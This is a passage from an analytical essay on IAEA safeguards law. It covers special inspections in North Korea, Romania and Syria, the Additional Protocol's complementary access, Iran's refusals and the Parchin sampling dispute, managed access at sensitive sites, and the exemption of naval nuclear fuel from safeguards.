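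The Board then met in closed session, because the evidence included confidential safeguards information. Staff showed the governors the satellite images, including those of the waste site before and after its burial. One of the former officials recalls that the Board had never before been given such a presentation about a single state. On 25 February the Board decided, without a vote, that access to the information and the two sites was "essential and urgent", and told Blix to report back within a month.

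North Korea replied on 10 March that it could not consider receiving a team, because the United States and South Korea had resumed their "Team Spirit" military exercise and the country was in a state of "semi-war". Blix answered the same day that this could not impede the safeguards agreement. On 12 March North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence, and predicted demands to open "one military site today and another tomorrow". Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement was still in force, because withdrawal requires three months' notice. Four days later North Korea wrote that it could not receive inspection teams, which also blocked ad hoc inspections for the time being.

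Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. Choi answered on 30 March that North Korea was willing to consult about the agreement but not about a special inspection. On 1 April, 51 days after the formal request, the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council.

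North Korea's objection to the use of third-party information was legally weak. The test in Article 73(b) is whether the information available from the state is adequate, and samples from North Korea's own plant had already raised doubts about that. The agency used the satellite pictures mainly to decide where to look. The objection that the sites were military was also weak. Blix argued that military equipment does not exempt a site from inspection, and if it did, a state could close any building to inspectors by moving such equipment into it. Both objections were stronger politically, because North Korea regarded the United States as an enemy in an unfinished war and the agency was asking it to open military buildings identified from a foreign government's satellite pictures.

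The finding rested on North Korea's refusal, not on proof of a hidden stock. In November 1993 Blix told the UN General Assembly that the agency "has not asserted" that North Korea was diverting material for weapons, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. A properly made request had let the IAEA establish a breach without proving diversion, but had not got inspectors into either site. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE, an anti-nuclear group. In December Blix reported to the Board that there had been no inspection activity since September and that the inconsistencies were unresolved, according to an IAEA paper for the 1994 General Conference.

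### Romania and Syria

The IAEA had already used the same power easily in Romania, where the state wanted the inspection. In 1992 the new government asked for one because it suspected that Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime had separated small amounts of plutonium in 1985 without declaring it. That June the Board asked Blix to report the non-compliance to the Security Council, but only "for information purposes". When a government exposes its predecessor's breach, it has little reason to dispute access and the Board has little reason to punish it.

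The agency had not used the power again by 2022, when Fisher and Mayhew wrote that it had become "profoundly politicised" and risked weakening from lack of use. The agency had been reluctant to use it even before the North Korean dispute. The former officials in PNNL's recordings explain that the agency avoided special inspections because a request marked a state as a suspect. Governments take a request as an accusation, although under paragraph 73(b) it means only that the agency's information is inadequate.

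In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The next year, American officials described it as a secret nuclear reactor. Syria allowed the IAEA some inspections but refused others, and later cleared the site. The agency made ordinary requests for access and never asked for a special inspection.

In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance on that basis. This was the same legal result as in North Korea, reached without a special inspection. However, the finding rested on a technical judgement about a destroyed building, and Syria could go on denying it. Syria would have found it much harder to deny that it had disobeyed an "essential and urgent" call from the Board.

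Access improved in 2024, when the agency took samples at three other locations that it considered related to the site. Samples from one contained a significant number of man-made particles of natural uranium, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, granted the agency unrestricted access in talks with Grossi in Damascus. The agreement covered four locations, as Kroepke (2025) reported in *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*.

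Syria then voluntarily disclosed a site that the IAEA had not known about, and invited the agency to inspect it, in a letter of 17 July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Grossi visited the site in August and also went to Deir ez-Zor, where the agency was already inspecting and excavating. The Deir ez-Zor site had been closed for 18 years.

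The agency settled the old argument by confirming that the building had been a reactor under construction. It also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at the newly disclosed site, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods. Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that Syria supplied the missing accounting reports and design information, and that the material will stay in the country under IAEA seals and surveillance. One of the three related locations had been for making fuel or converting uranium, and another was meant for reprocessing.

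On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end its 2011 finding. It encouraged Syria to continue the excavation (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). The reactor's purpose is still disputed. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told Zappei that there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea.

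An early special inspection might have helped at the three related locations. The agency knew where they were, and one still held uranium particles in 2024, so samples taken there around 2008 would probably have found some too. Assad might well have refused, but the Board would then have had a clear refusal to act on years before 2011. The agency could not have inspected the uranium store this way, because a special inspection needs a known location and the agency learned of the store only when Syria disclosed it.

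### Must a declaration be complete as well as correct?

The dispute over North Korea was largely about whether its initial report left anything out. Joyner argues that the IAEA has no general mandate to investigate whether a state's report is complete. In a 2013 report on Iran, the agency claimed that paragraph 2 "authorizes and requires" it to look into undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Joyner disputed that claim in *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (Arms Control Law, 2013).

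Even when a state's declared stocks are all in order, the IAEA holds that it may withhold its assurance that all the state's material is in peaceful use until it has resolved doubts about hidden material. Joyner argues that the agency should confirm that the declared material is accounted for, and that it may pursue other doubts only through a special inspection.

Rockwood's argument starts with the word "all" in paragraph 2, as does Ford's in *"All" materials means all materials* (2012). She adds evidence from the negotiations of 1970 and 1971, when the drafters rejected South Africa's proposal that safeguards "shall be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". Twenty years later, the Board ordered the agency to check whether South Africa's own declaration was complete. Rockwood's source for the negotiations is a review written in 1984, well before the discoveries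 in Iraq, so the agency cannot have invented this account in response to them.

In Arms Control Law, Joyner argues from the rest of the safeguards agreement that the IAEA's "tools equal its authority". Nearly all the agreement's procedures are for checking what the state has declared, and it would be odd to give the agency a broad duty but the means to perform only half of it. Joyner also quotes David Fischer's official history of the IAEA, which describes the 1971 system as largely an audit of the state's accounts. He adds that if the agency could already search anywhere for undeclared material, the Additional Protocol would be pointless and might even reduce the agency's powers, because it limits access.

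The last argument is against a claim that Rockwood and Ford do not make. In his exchange with Joyner in *IAEA Legal Standards*, Ford denies that the agency has unlimited powers of search. Rockwood holds that the agreement provides the mandate but few tools, and that the protocol adds better ones. Fischer's history also supports Joyner less than it seems to, because the passage Joyner quotes also records that negotiators accepted "no limit on the IAEA's access rights" once the state agreed to a special inspection or the Board found one urgent and essential. Joyner himself accepts that the agency can use special inspections to pursue undeclared material.

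The wording of INFCIRC/153 gives some support to both Joyner and the IAEA. Under paragraph 30, the agency's technical conclusion covers only material balance areas, which supports Joyner because hidden material is not in any such area. But paragraph 19, which the Board relied on against North Korea, concerns the diversion of material "required to be safeguarded", not just of declared material. That includes hidden material, because a state must put its material under safeguards whether or not it has reported it.

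The IAEA can rely on past practice more against some states than others. Joyner cites the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling to argue that the Board cannot interpret a safeguards agreement for the parties. In that case the court refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as evidence of an agreed reading. The same reasoning helps a state that has consistently objected to the IAEA's view much more than one that has gone along with checks on completeness.

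Some critics take the middle position that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared material but may not look for them. Rockwood answers that the agency is unlikely to find anything if it does not look. The distinction also has no basis in paragraph 73(b), where the test is whether the agency's information is adequate, not how the agency came to doubt it.

On balance, the IAEA may ask whether a declaration is complete, judge this from the information it has, and decline to give an assurance it cannot support, all without entering a building. But Joyner is right that to enter an undeclared site in a state without an Additional Protocol, the agency has to follow the procedure in paragraph 77.

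### The "state-level concept"

A related dispute began in 2012 over how the agency plans its inspections. Under what it calls the state-level concept, the Secretariat evaluates everything it knows about a state as a whole and adapts its inspections to that state. It was already doing this for states whose declarations it had concluded were correct and complete. For example, if the agency was confident that a state had no secret reprocessing plant, it could inspect a power reactor fueled with low-enriched uranium once a year instead of four times, because the reactor's spent fuel is of little use for weapons without such a plant. In 2010 the Secretariat announced plans to extend the concept to all states.

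Russia objected, and other states shared some of its concerns. Rockwood found this surprising, because Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. The critics feared that the Secretariat would make political and subjective judgements about states. They wanted definitions of terms such as "safeguards-relevant information" and questioned whether the Secretariat could proceed without approval from the Board or the General Conference. Some suggested that the Secretariat was asking states to accept measures that their agreements did not cover.

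INFCIRC/153 already allows the agency to treat states differently based on the factors in paragraph 81, which include a state's nuclear fuel cycle and its nuclear links with other countries. Those factors are technical, though. An overall assessment that draws on many kinds of information leaves more room for bias, so the critics had good reason to ask which information counts and how the Secretariat weighs it.

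The complaint about new obligations is weaker, because an internal method of evaluation cannot give the Secretariat any access beyond what the safeguards agreement allows. The ceilings on routine inspection still apply. If the Secretariat's assessment of a state leads it to suspect an undeclared site, it still has to use paragraph 77 or, if the state has one, the Additional Protocol.

The critics were right that the Board had not approved the concept. The General Conference asked for an explanation in 2012, and the Director General, Yukiya Amano, supplied an 11-page report the following August. The Board only took note of it, as it had with the earlier scheme in 2002. Rockwood says that "taking note" implies neither approval nor disapproval, so the Secretariat could not claim that the Board had endorsed the concept. Whether the Secretariat needed an endorsement depends on how it used the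 concept. It would not need one to choose how often to visit a reactor within the agreed limits, because that is part of its ordinary work.

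## Using the wider access of the Additional Protocol

A state that adopts the Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit places with no declared nuclear material, without the negotiation that a special inspection requires. These visits are called complementary access.

The Secretariat sent the Board a draft of the protocol in May 1996. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) describes how Committee 24 used this draft as the starting point for negotiating the 1997 model. The Secretariat had by then dropped some of its ideas, including a plan to verify certain imports.

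The article numbers below refer to the Model Additional Protocol. Slovenia's protocol, signed in 1998, follows the model's text, and Uradni list RS's *Zakon o ratifikaciji Dodatnega protokola* (2000) contains the protocol in English.

### What the state must declare

Under Article 2, the state describes the parts of its nuclear industry that material accounting does not cover. It declares any research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. It also declares its uranium mines, any stock of more than ten tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. For each nuclear site, it supplies a map and explains the use of every building.

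One annex to the protocol lists 15 industrial activities that the state must declare, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material). Another lists equipment and materials whose export the state must report every quarter. The agency can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. If a state has bought reactor-grade graphite but declared nothing that would use it, inspectors can raise the inconsistency.

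Some of these duties are weaker, in that a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment or reprocessing, and to describe activities next to a site if the agency thinks they may be connected with it. The second duty matters because the state itself draws the boundary of each site.

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and most updates by 15 May each year.

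### Where inspectors may go, and for what reason

Article 5 lists the places open to complementary access, Article 4 the permitted reasons, and Article 6 what inspectors may do there.

| Place | Permitted reason | Main activities | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site (5.a(i)) | To assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, on a selective basis | Looking around, environmental samples, radiation detectors, seals | No substitute |
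| Declared mines, uranium stocks, exempted material and certain waste (5.a(ii)) | The same | As above except seals, plus counting and measuring material and examining records of it | No substitute |
| Decommissioned plants (5.a(iii)) | To confirm that the plant is out of use | As for a nuclear site | No substitute |
| Other declared places, such as research laboratories and centrifuge workshops (5.b) | To resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency in it | Looking around, environmental samples, radiation detectors, production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, without delay |
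| Any other location the agency names (5.c) | The same as for 5.b | Environmental samples; if these do not settle the question, looking around and radiation detectors | Every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or by other means, without delay |

Environmental samples are mostly swipes of dust, soil or vegetation, in which a laboratory can find microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" seek to verify the declarations (Article 4.a), so it could not, for example, schedule yearly visits to every declared workshop. It may still make spot checks on nuclear sites and at mines without suspecting anything. Elsewhere it needs a question or an inconsistency to resolve, but not evidence of diversion.

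The protocol thus closes the gap over centrifuge workshops. Suppose a state declares a workshop that makes 1,000 rotor tubes a year, but the state's enrichment plants have received only 600 centrifuges. The agency can ask about the other 400 tubes and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, visit the workshop and read its shipping records.

The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. On a nuclear site that inspectors are already visiting for design verification or for an ad hoc or routine inspection, it can ask for access to another building at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The two-hour notice never applies to a location away from such a site, though press reports often treat it as the general rule. The notice must be in writing and give the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. The visit takes place during working hours unless the state agrees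 otherwise.

If a question or inconsistency arises, Article 4.d requires the agency to let the state explain before it requests access. The agency may request access first if delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because someone could clean the building in the meantime. In either case, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

A state may offer a substitute for access only at places under 5.b and 5.c, and only if it is "unable" to provide access. A state whose courts refuse a warrant for a private laboratory might qualify, but a state that simply does not want the visit would not. A state may also ask for managed access, which protects secrets during a visit but must not prevent inspectors from answering their question.

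The protocol also makes it easier to get inspectors into the country. Under Article 11, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months, so the agency no longer needs the state's explicit approval. The state must then issue a multiple-entry visa within a month of a request, and the visa must be valid for at least a year.

The main difference between complementary access and a special inspection is the state's duty to allow it. A special inspection at a new location needs the state's agreement, but under Article 5 the state "shall provide" complementary access. If it refuses, the agency can point to a breach without first having to establish that the visit was necessary.

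### Voluntary in law, standard in practice

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines brought a protocol into force in 2025, and Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. This brought the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol to 140, according to figures the EU gave the Board in June 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states and India bring the total number of states with protocols to 146, but their protocols differ considerably from the model, according to NTI (2021), an American non-profit organisation.

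Several states with significant nuclear programmes have no Additional Protocol in force. At the end of 2024, the status list in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* showed that Algeria had signed a protocol but not brought it into force, and it had no entry for Argentina. Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not signed one either. Brazil and Argentina point to the joint inspectorate through which they already check each other, while Egypt objects to taking on more duties while Israel stays outside the NPT. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it.

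These states are within their rights. Article III of the NPT requires a safeguards agreement but does not mention an additional protocol, since states drafted the model for one almost 30 years later. The model's foreword, reprinted in NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), asks the Director General to use the model as the standard text for protocols with states that have comprehensive agreements. This determines what such a protocol must contain but does not require a state to have one. The parties to the NPT accepted in 2010 that concluding a protocol is each state's sovereign decision, and that the protocol binds a state once it is in force.

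Supporters of the protocol go further. The EU told the UN General Assembly that comprehensive agreements together with protocols are "the current verification standard under Article III of the NPT". The EU and 47 states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, backed a working paper, *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards*. The IAEA's members as a whole have used milder language, stressing "the importance" of the model protocol in a 2024 General Conference resolution.

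The EU's phrase overstates the law. Practice can settle the meaning of a treaty only if it shows that the parties agree, and Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have openly declined to take part. But the phrase fairly describes what the agency needs, because the IAEA draws its "broader conclusion", that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, only for states with both instruments. For 2024 it drew that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both, and for 61 it could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

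A planned nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia will test the Additional Protocol's status as the standard, because it does not require one. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reported in November 2026 that a related text on inspections, sent to the IAEA's Board for approval, instead gives inspectors access to any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. These are the protocol's notice periods, but the text has no equivalent of the protocol's Article 5.c, so inspectors could not use it to reach an undeclared location. Grossi, the IAEA's chief, called the outcome "very satisfactory" while acknowledging that many consider the protocol the standard. He is also a candidate for UN Secretary-General and needs at least US acquiescence to get the post.

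### Iran's refusal in 2020

The best-known dispute over Article 5.c began while Iran was applying its protocol without having ratified it. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken an archive on Iran's past nuclear weapons work from a Tehran warehouse, and it shared the material with the IAEA. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that another Tehran warehouse, at Turquzabad, was a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

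In July and August 2019 the agency asked Iran about three more places, which it did not name publicly until later. It suspected that Iran had drilled and processed a disc of uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran. It thought that Varamin, south-east of the capital, might have been a small plant for converting uranium ore, and that Iran might have tested explosives outdoors at Marivan, near Abadeh in the centre of the country. All the suspected work would have taken place by about 2003. The agency did not publish its evidence, but outside analysts traced much of it to the archive.

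Iran did not give substantive answers. In late January 2020 the agency asked for access under Article 5.c to take samples at Varamin and Marivan. It did not ask to visit Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had razed in 2003 and 2004.

Iran refused both visits. It argued that allegations about past activities did not oblige it to respond, and that material it said foreign intelligence services had fabricated gave the agency no legal ground for access. It added that the Board had closed its inquiry into Iran's past work in December 2015, as part of that year's nuclear deal with six world powers.

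On 19 June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate fully and give prompt access to the two locations. France, Germany and Britain proposed the resolution, which passed by 25 votes to 2, with Russia and China voting against it and 7 countries abstaining.

Grossi travelled to Tehran in August, and on the 26th he and Iran issued a joint statement. Iran agreed to provide the access "voluntarily", which let it keep its legal objection. The agency said that, based on the information it then had, it had no further requests for access to undeclared locations. Inspectors took samples at one location within days and at the other in September, seven to eight months after the first request. Laboratories later found particles of processed uranium in samples from both.

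In 2023 Iran suggested that the particles at Marivan had come from a laboratory at a mine that another country had once operated there. The agency accepted this as a possible explanation and had no further questions. But Iran never explained the uranium at Varamin or Turquzabad to the agency's satisfaction. In May 2025 the IAEA assessed that both places, together with Lavisan-Shian, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the agency, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the samples and other evidence suggested Iran had moved contaminated equipment and nuclear material, possibly including full cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, to an unknown location. Rauf also notes that the agency found no credible indications of a continuing weapons programme of that kind. Iran's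 handling of these questions became the basis of the Board's non-compliance finding in June 2025.

### When another state's information is enough

Iran's main objection has little support in the text of the Additional Protocol. Article 4.a(ii) requires a question about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete, but does not restrict where that question comes from. Under Article VIII of the IAEA Statute, member states should give the agency information they think would help it. The agency's legal position was also stronger here than in North Korea in 1993, when it had to show that the information available from the state was inadequate.

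The claim that the Board had closed the file is also weak. The Board could end its inquiry into what it knew in 2015, but it could not release Iran from its duty to declare all its nuclear material. Nor does the age of the events excuse Iran, because its safeguards agreement already applied at the time and any uranium left out of the accounts in 2003 is still missing from them.

Fabrication is a more serious worry, because a rival government could forge a document to discredit a state or to get foreigners into a military base, and the accused state may never see the original. Before asking for access, the agency should therefore check whether the information fits satellite images, trade records and its own earlier samples, and tell the state enough to make a real answer possible. In Iran's case, it allowed about five months between its last set of questions and its first request for access.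 By then, at least one tip from Israel had also led the agency to uranium, at Turquzabad.

Article 6.d adds a further safeguard by limiting what inspectors may do at a location the agency has named under 5.c, where a visit requires relatively little evidence. They begin with environmental samples and may look around more widely only if the results leave the question open. If the tip was false, clean samples are some of the best evidence the state could have that it was false.

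A credible report from another state can therefore be enough to justify taking samples, but a finding of non-compliance should rest on evidence that the agency has obtained or tested itself. Whether the requests were lawful depends on the grounds the agency had when it made them, not on the uranium that inspectors found in 2020.

Allowing a visit can still be politically difficult. A state that expects an attack has reason to fear that a visit will confirm the location or layout of a sensitive site to its enemies, even if the inspectors honor their duty of confidentiality. That fear makes Iran's refusal easier to understand, but the protocol provides for such concerns to be handled by negotiating how the visit takes place.

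### What ended in February 2021

The protocol enters into force when the state notifies the agency that it has met its constitutional requirements (Article 17.a). The state may declare that it will apply the protocol provisionally until then (Article 17.b).

Iran signed the Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and said it was already following it, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA Announces Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards* (2003). Ratification required a bill from the government, a vote in parliament and a review by the Guardians Council, a body of clerics and lawyers that can reject legislation. Analysts who spoke to RFE/RL at the time thought the council was unlikely to object. Iran never ratified the protocol. It stopped applying it in February 2006, after the Board had decided to report Iran to the Security Council, and started again in January 2016 under the nuclear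 deal.

The United States left the deal in 2018. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to end its voluntary application of the protocol unless sanctions relief came within two months. Iran told the agency in a letter of 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying the protocol on 23 February, ABC 17 News reported.

It is debatable whether Iran was free to stop applying the protocol. Article 17.b sets no minimum period for provisional application and no procedure for ending it. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, provisional application ends when a state gives notice that it does not intend to become a party, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Iran has not given that notice, so one could argue that it still had to apply the protocol. But the duty rested on a declaration that Iran was free not to make, and the agency has not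 relied on this argument.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, describes Iran's failure to apply the modified Code 3.1 as "contrary to its NPT Safeguards Agreement", but its failure to apply the protocol as contrary only to resolutions of the Security Council and the Board. The resolutions do not fully make up for Iran's failure to ratify the protocol, because the Council addressed the protocol with the phrase "calls upon", which is weaker than the language of decision it uses for binding orders.

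Since February 2021, Iran has not updated its declarations under the protocol, and inspectors have not had complementary access. They have also lost access to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges, some of which they had visited under the nuclear deal's separate monitoring terms. The IAEA therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has. If inspectors returned, they could count the machines Iran showed them, but they could not easily reconstruct more than five years of production and rule out a hidden stock.

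The agency kept its rights under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, including special inspections, but it lost the quicker access under the Additional Protocol that it had used at Varamin and Marivan. The agency says that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If Iran had ratified the protocol, turning inspectors away in 2021 would have clearly breached a treaty in force, though ratification would not have prevented Iran from doing so. Under the model agreement, safeguards last as long as the state is a party to the NPT, and the protocol has no separate exit clause.

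## Limiting what inspectors may see: secrets, military exemptions and domestic law

Inspectors who have a right to enter a building don't have a right to see everything in it. A state may hide commercial and technical secrets, take nuclear material out of safeguards for certain military uses, and insist that inspectors respect the rights of private owners. A cheating state can misuse any of these limits, so the treaties that allow them usually try to leave inspectors another way to check compliance.

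### Managed access

Under Article 7 of the Model Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, in which it and the agency agree on what inspectors will see and do. The state can ask for this to keep weapons-relevant know-how from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercially sensitive information. It can say in its declaration where it expects to ask for managed access. The arrangement must not prevent inspectors from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

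Part of the concern about know-how is that inspectors come from many countries, and one who studies a centrifuge closely could take knowledge of its design home. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took such designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons.

Whether a state may cover something depends on what the inspectors are trying to find out. If they want to know whether a workshop that makes missile parts has ever handled uranium, the owner can put sheets over the parts and lead them along a fixed route, because they can still swipe the floor and air ducts for particles. But if they want to know whether the workshop makes centrifuge rotors, the sheets may hide the evidence. The state then has to offer something else, such as letting inspectors measure the covered objects or look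 under a few sheets of their choice. An AI data centre would raise the same issue, since it holds customers' data and trained models.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons for all its parties, has more detailed rules. Under its *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, one party can demand a challenge inspection on another's territory. The inspection follows a tight timetable, and only inspectors specially designated for the task may carry it out. Unlike Article 7 of the protocol, these rules expressly let the inspected state protect its national security. It may remove papers, shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

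The state may also ask inspectors to choose a set number or share of the buildings and look only in those. This is more likely to detect cheating spread across several buildings than cheating confined to one. If inspectors choose 20 of 100 similar buildings and one contains a weapons workshop, they have a 20% chance of finding it. If five contain workshops, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 68%.

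Under the Convention, the inspected state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it gives less than full access, it must try to resolve the concern by other means, and it may not use managed access to hide a breach. These rules seem sound, but they went untested in a challenge inspection for the Convention's first 25 years because no state demanded one. Managed access has a longer record between the two nuclear superpowers. Mayhew and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles already provided for it at missile bases.

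### Centrifuge halls

States and the IAEA had to balance access and secrecy at enrichment plants well before the Additional Protocol. Centrifuges are connected by pipes in groups called cascades. The same centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium if the operator changes the piping or feeds the product through again. Inspectors who only measure uranium at the plant's declared entry and exit points could miss this, so they need to enter the cascade hall, where the most sensitive technology is.

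From 1980 to 1983 the Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked out a compromise. The project brought together the United States, Japan, Australia and the three countries behind Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands) with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. The compromise covered plants that declared enrichment of no more than 5%. Inspectors would do most of their accounting outside the cascade halls but could also enter the halls without advance warning a limited number of times a year, roughly four to twelve at a large plant. The operator had to let them in within two hours of their request.

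In two hours, an operator can cover a machine or put away drawings, but cannot empty a cascade that has been making highly enriched uranium, restore the pipes and remove the traces. Inspectors follow an agreed route inside the hall, look for changes in the piping and can take radiation measurements to check the enrichment. The scheme needed no new treaty, because the agency and each state could write the details into the technical attachment for the plant. It applied equally to competing companies, so none had to reveal more than its rivals.

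The scheme is much better at catching enrichment to undeclared levels than undeclared production of low-enriched uranium. An operator could secretly feed in extra natural uranium and make more low-enriched uranium than the plant declares without changing anything that inspectors would notice on their route. The swipe samples that the agency introduced in the 1990s can reveal particles of the wrong enrichment, but they would not expose this extra uranium because its enrichment would match the plant's declaration.

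In February and March 2004, Brazil refused to let inspectors see equipment at a new enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, saying it had to protect its technology. Inspectors found much of the plant hidden behind walls and coverings. Brazil had no Additional Protocol, so it could not rely on the protocol's Article 7. It had declared the plant, and the agency had to be able to check the plant's design.

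The agency needed to see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges more than the rotors and bearings inside them. Rotors and bearings show how well a centrifuge works, while pipes and valves show where the uranium goes. If screens hid the pipes, inspectors could not rule out a concealed point for drawing off uranium. In November 2004 the two sides agreed in principle that inspectors could see the piping and valves but not the centrifuges themselves.

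This was a reasonable compromise, though it left some uncertainty about the plant's capacity. Inspectors who cannot examine a centrifuge have to work out from operating data how much uranium it can enrich. A state that understated the figure could use the spare capacity to enrich undeclared uranium.

### Who takes the samples: Parchin

The dispute at Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran, was over whether an inspected state may collect the evidence itself. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there in 2000 for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. It asked to see the building in early 2012, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

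Iran and the agency agreed to a confidential arrangement in July 2015, alongside the nuclear deal. In September, Iranian staff swiped surfaces in the building without inspectors beside them, while the agency monitored the process by other means. Amano, then the Director General, and the agency's head of safeguards visited the building and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation.

Critics said a state under suspicion should not take its own samples. Amano replied that the agency's procedures had ensured the samples were authentic. Such procedures can prevent most tampering if the agency chooses the spots, supplies clean cloths and containers, watches every swipe on camera and seals the samples at once. However, inspectors in the room can also react to what they see, for example by swiping behind a new panel. Because the arrangement was confidential, outsiders could not judge how well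 it made up for the inspectors' absence.

The results did not clear Iran. In its final assessment that December, the agency reported two particles that appeared to be man-made natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. It also found that its evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had been used to store chemicals, and that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined verification. More evidence was probably lost because of the delay of more than three years than because of the sampling method. The sampling arrangement used at Parchin did not become standard practice, since inspectors took the samples themselves at Varamin and Marivan in 2020.

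### Taking submarine fuel out of safeguards

Covering a machine hides it only during a visit, but a state can keep nuclear material away from inspectors for years by using it to power a submarine. The NPT bars states without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives, but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes. It requires safeguards only on peaceful activities. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets out how a state can take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use.

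*Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2017) describes how a state can suspend safeguards on nuclear material for a military use such as naval propulsion. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that it does not break an earlier promise, covered by IAEA safeguards, to use the material only for peaceful purposes. It must also make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended. The two then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material and of any exports. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

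The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. Under paragraph 14(c), that consent may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The agency therefore cannot object to the submarine or demand its reactor design, but it can object if the state wants to end safeguards too early.

American and British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and one submarine's fuel can be enough for many bombs. If a state said this much uranium was in a reactor at sea, inspectors might be unable to check for decades. Rockwood warns that careless use of paragraph 14 could "greatly increase" the potential for undetected diversion.

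The main protection is to keep the time that nuclear material spends outside safeguards as short as possible. The drafters of INFCIRC/153 agreed, without writing it into the text, that enrichment, reprocessing, transport and storage are not military in themselves. A state therefore cannot exclude its enrichment plant from safeguards just because some of the product will go to the navy. It is harder to say exactly when fuel becomes military after enrichment, partly because the agency is not allowed to see classified information about the fuel's military use.

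Canada raised this problem in the late 1980s, when it was considering nuclear submarines. It planned to send Canadian uranium to a nuclear-weapon state, which would enrich it, make it into fuel and return it inside a reactor. One Canadian option would have ended safeguards before the uranium left Canada. The Secretariat preferred that Canada report the finished fuel or reactor before importing it, add it to its inventory and then withdraw it from safeguards. Canada also considered bypassing paragraph 14 with a direct transfer between armed forces. To prevent this, the agency decided to offer the option of ending safeguards before export as a less desirable alternative. Canada then gave up the plan.

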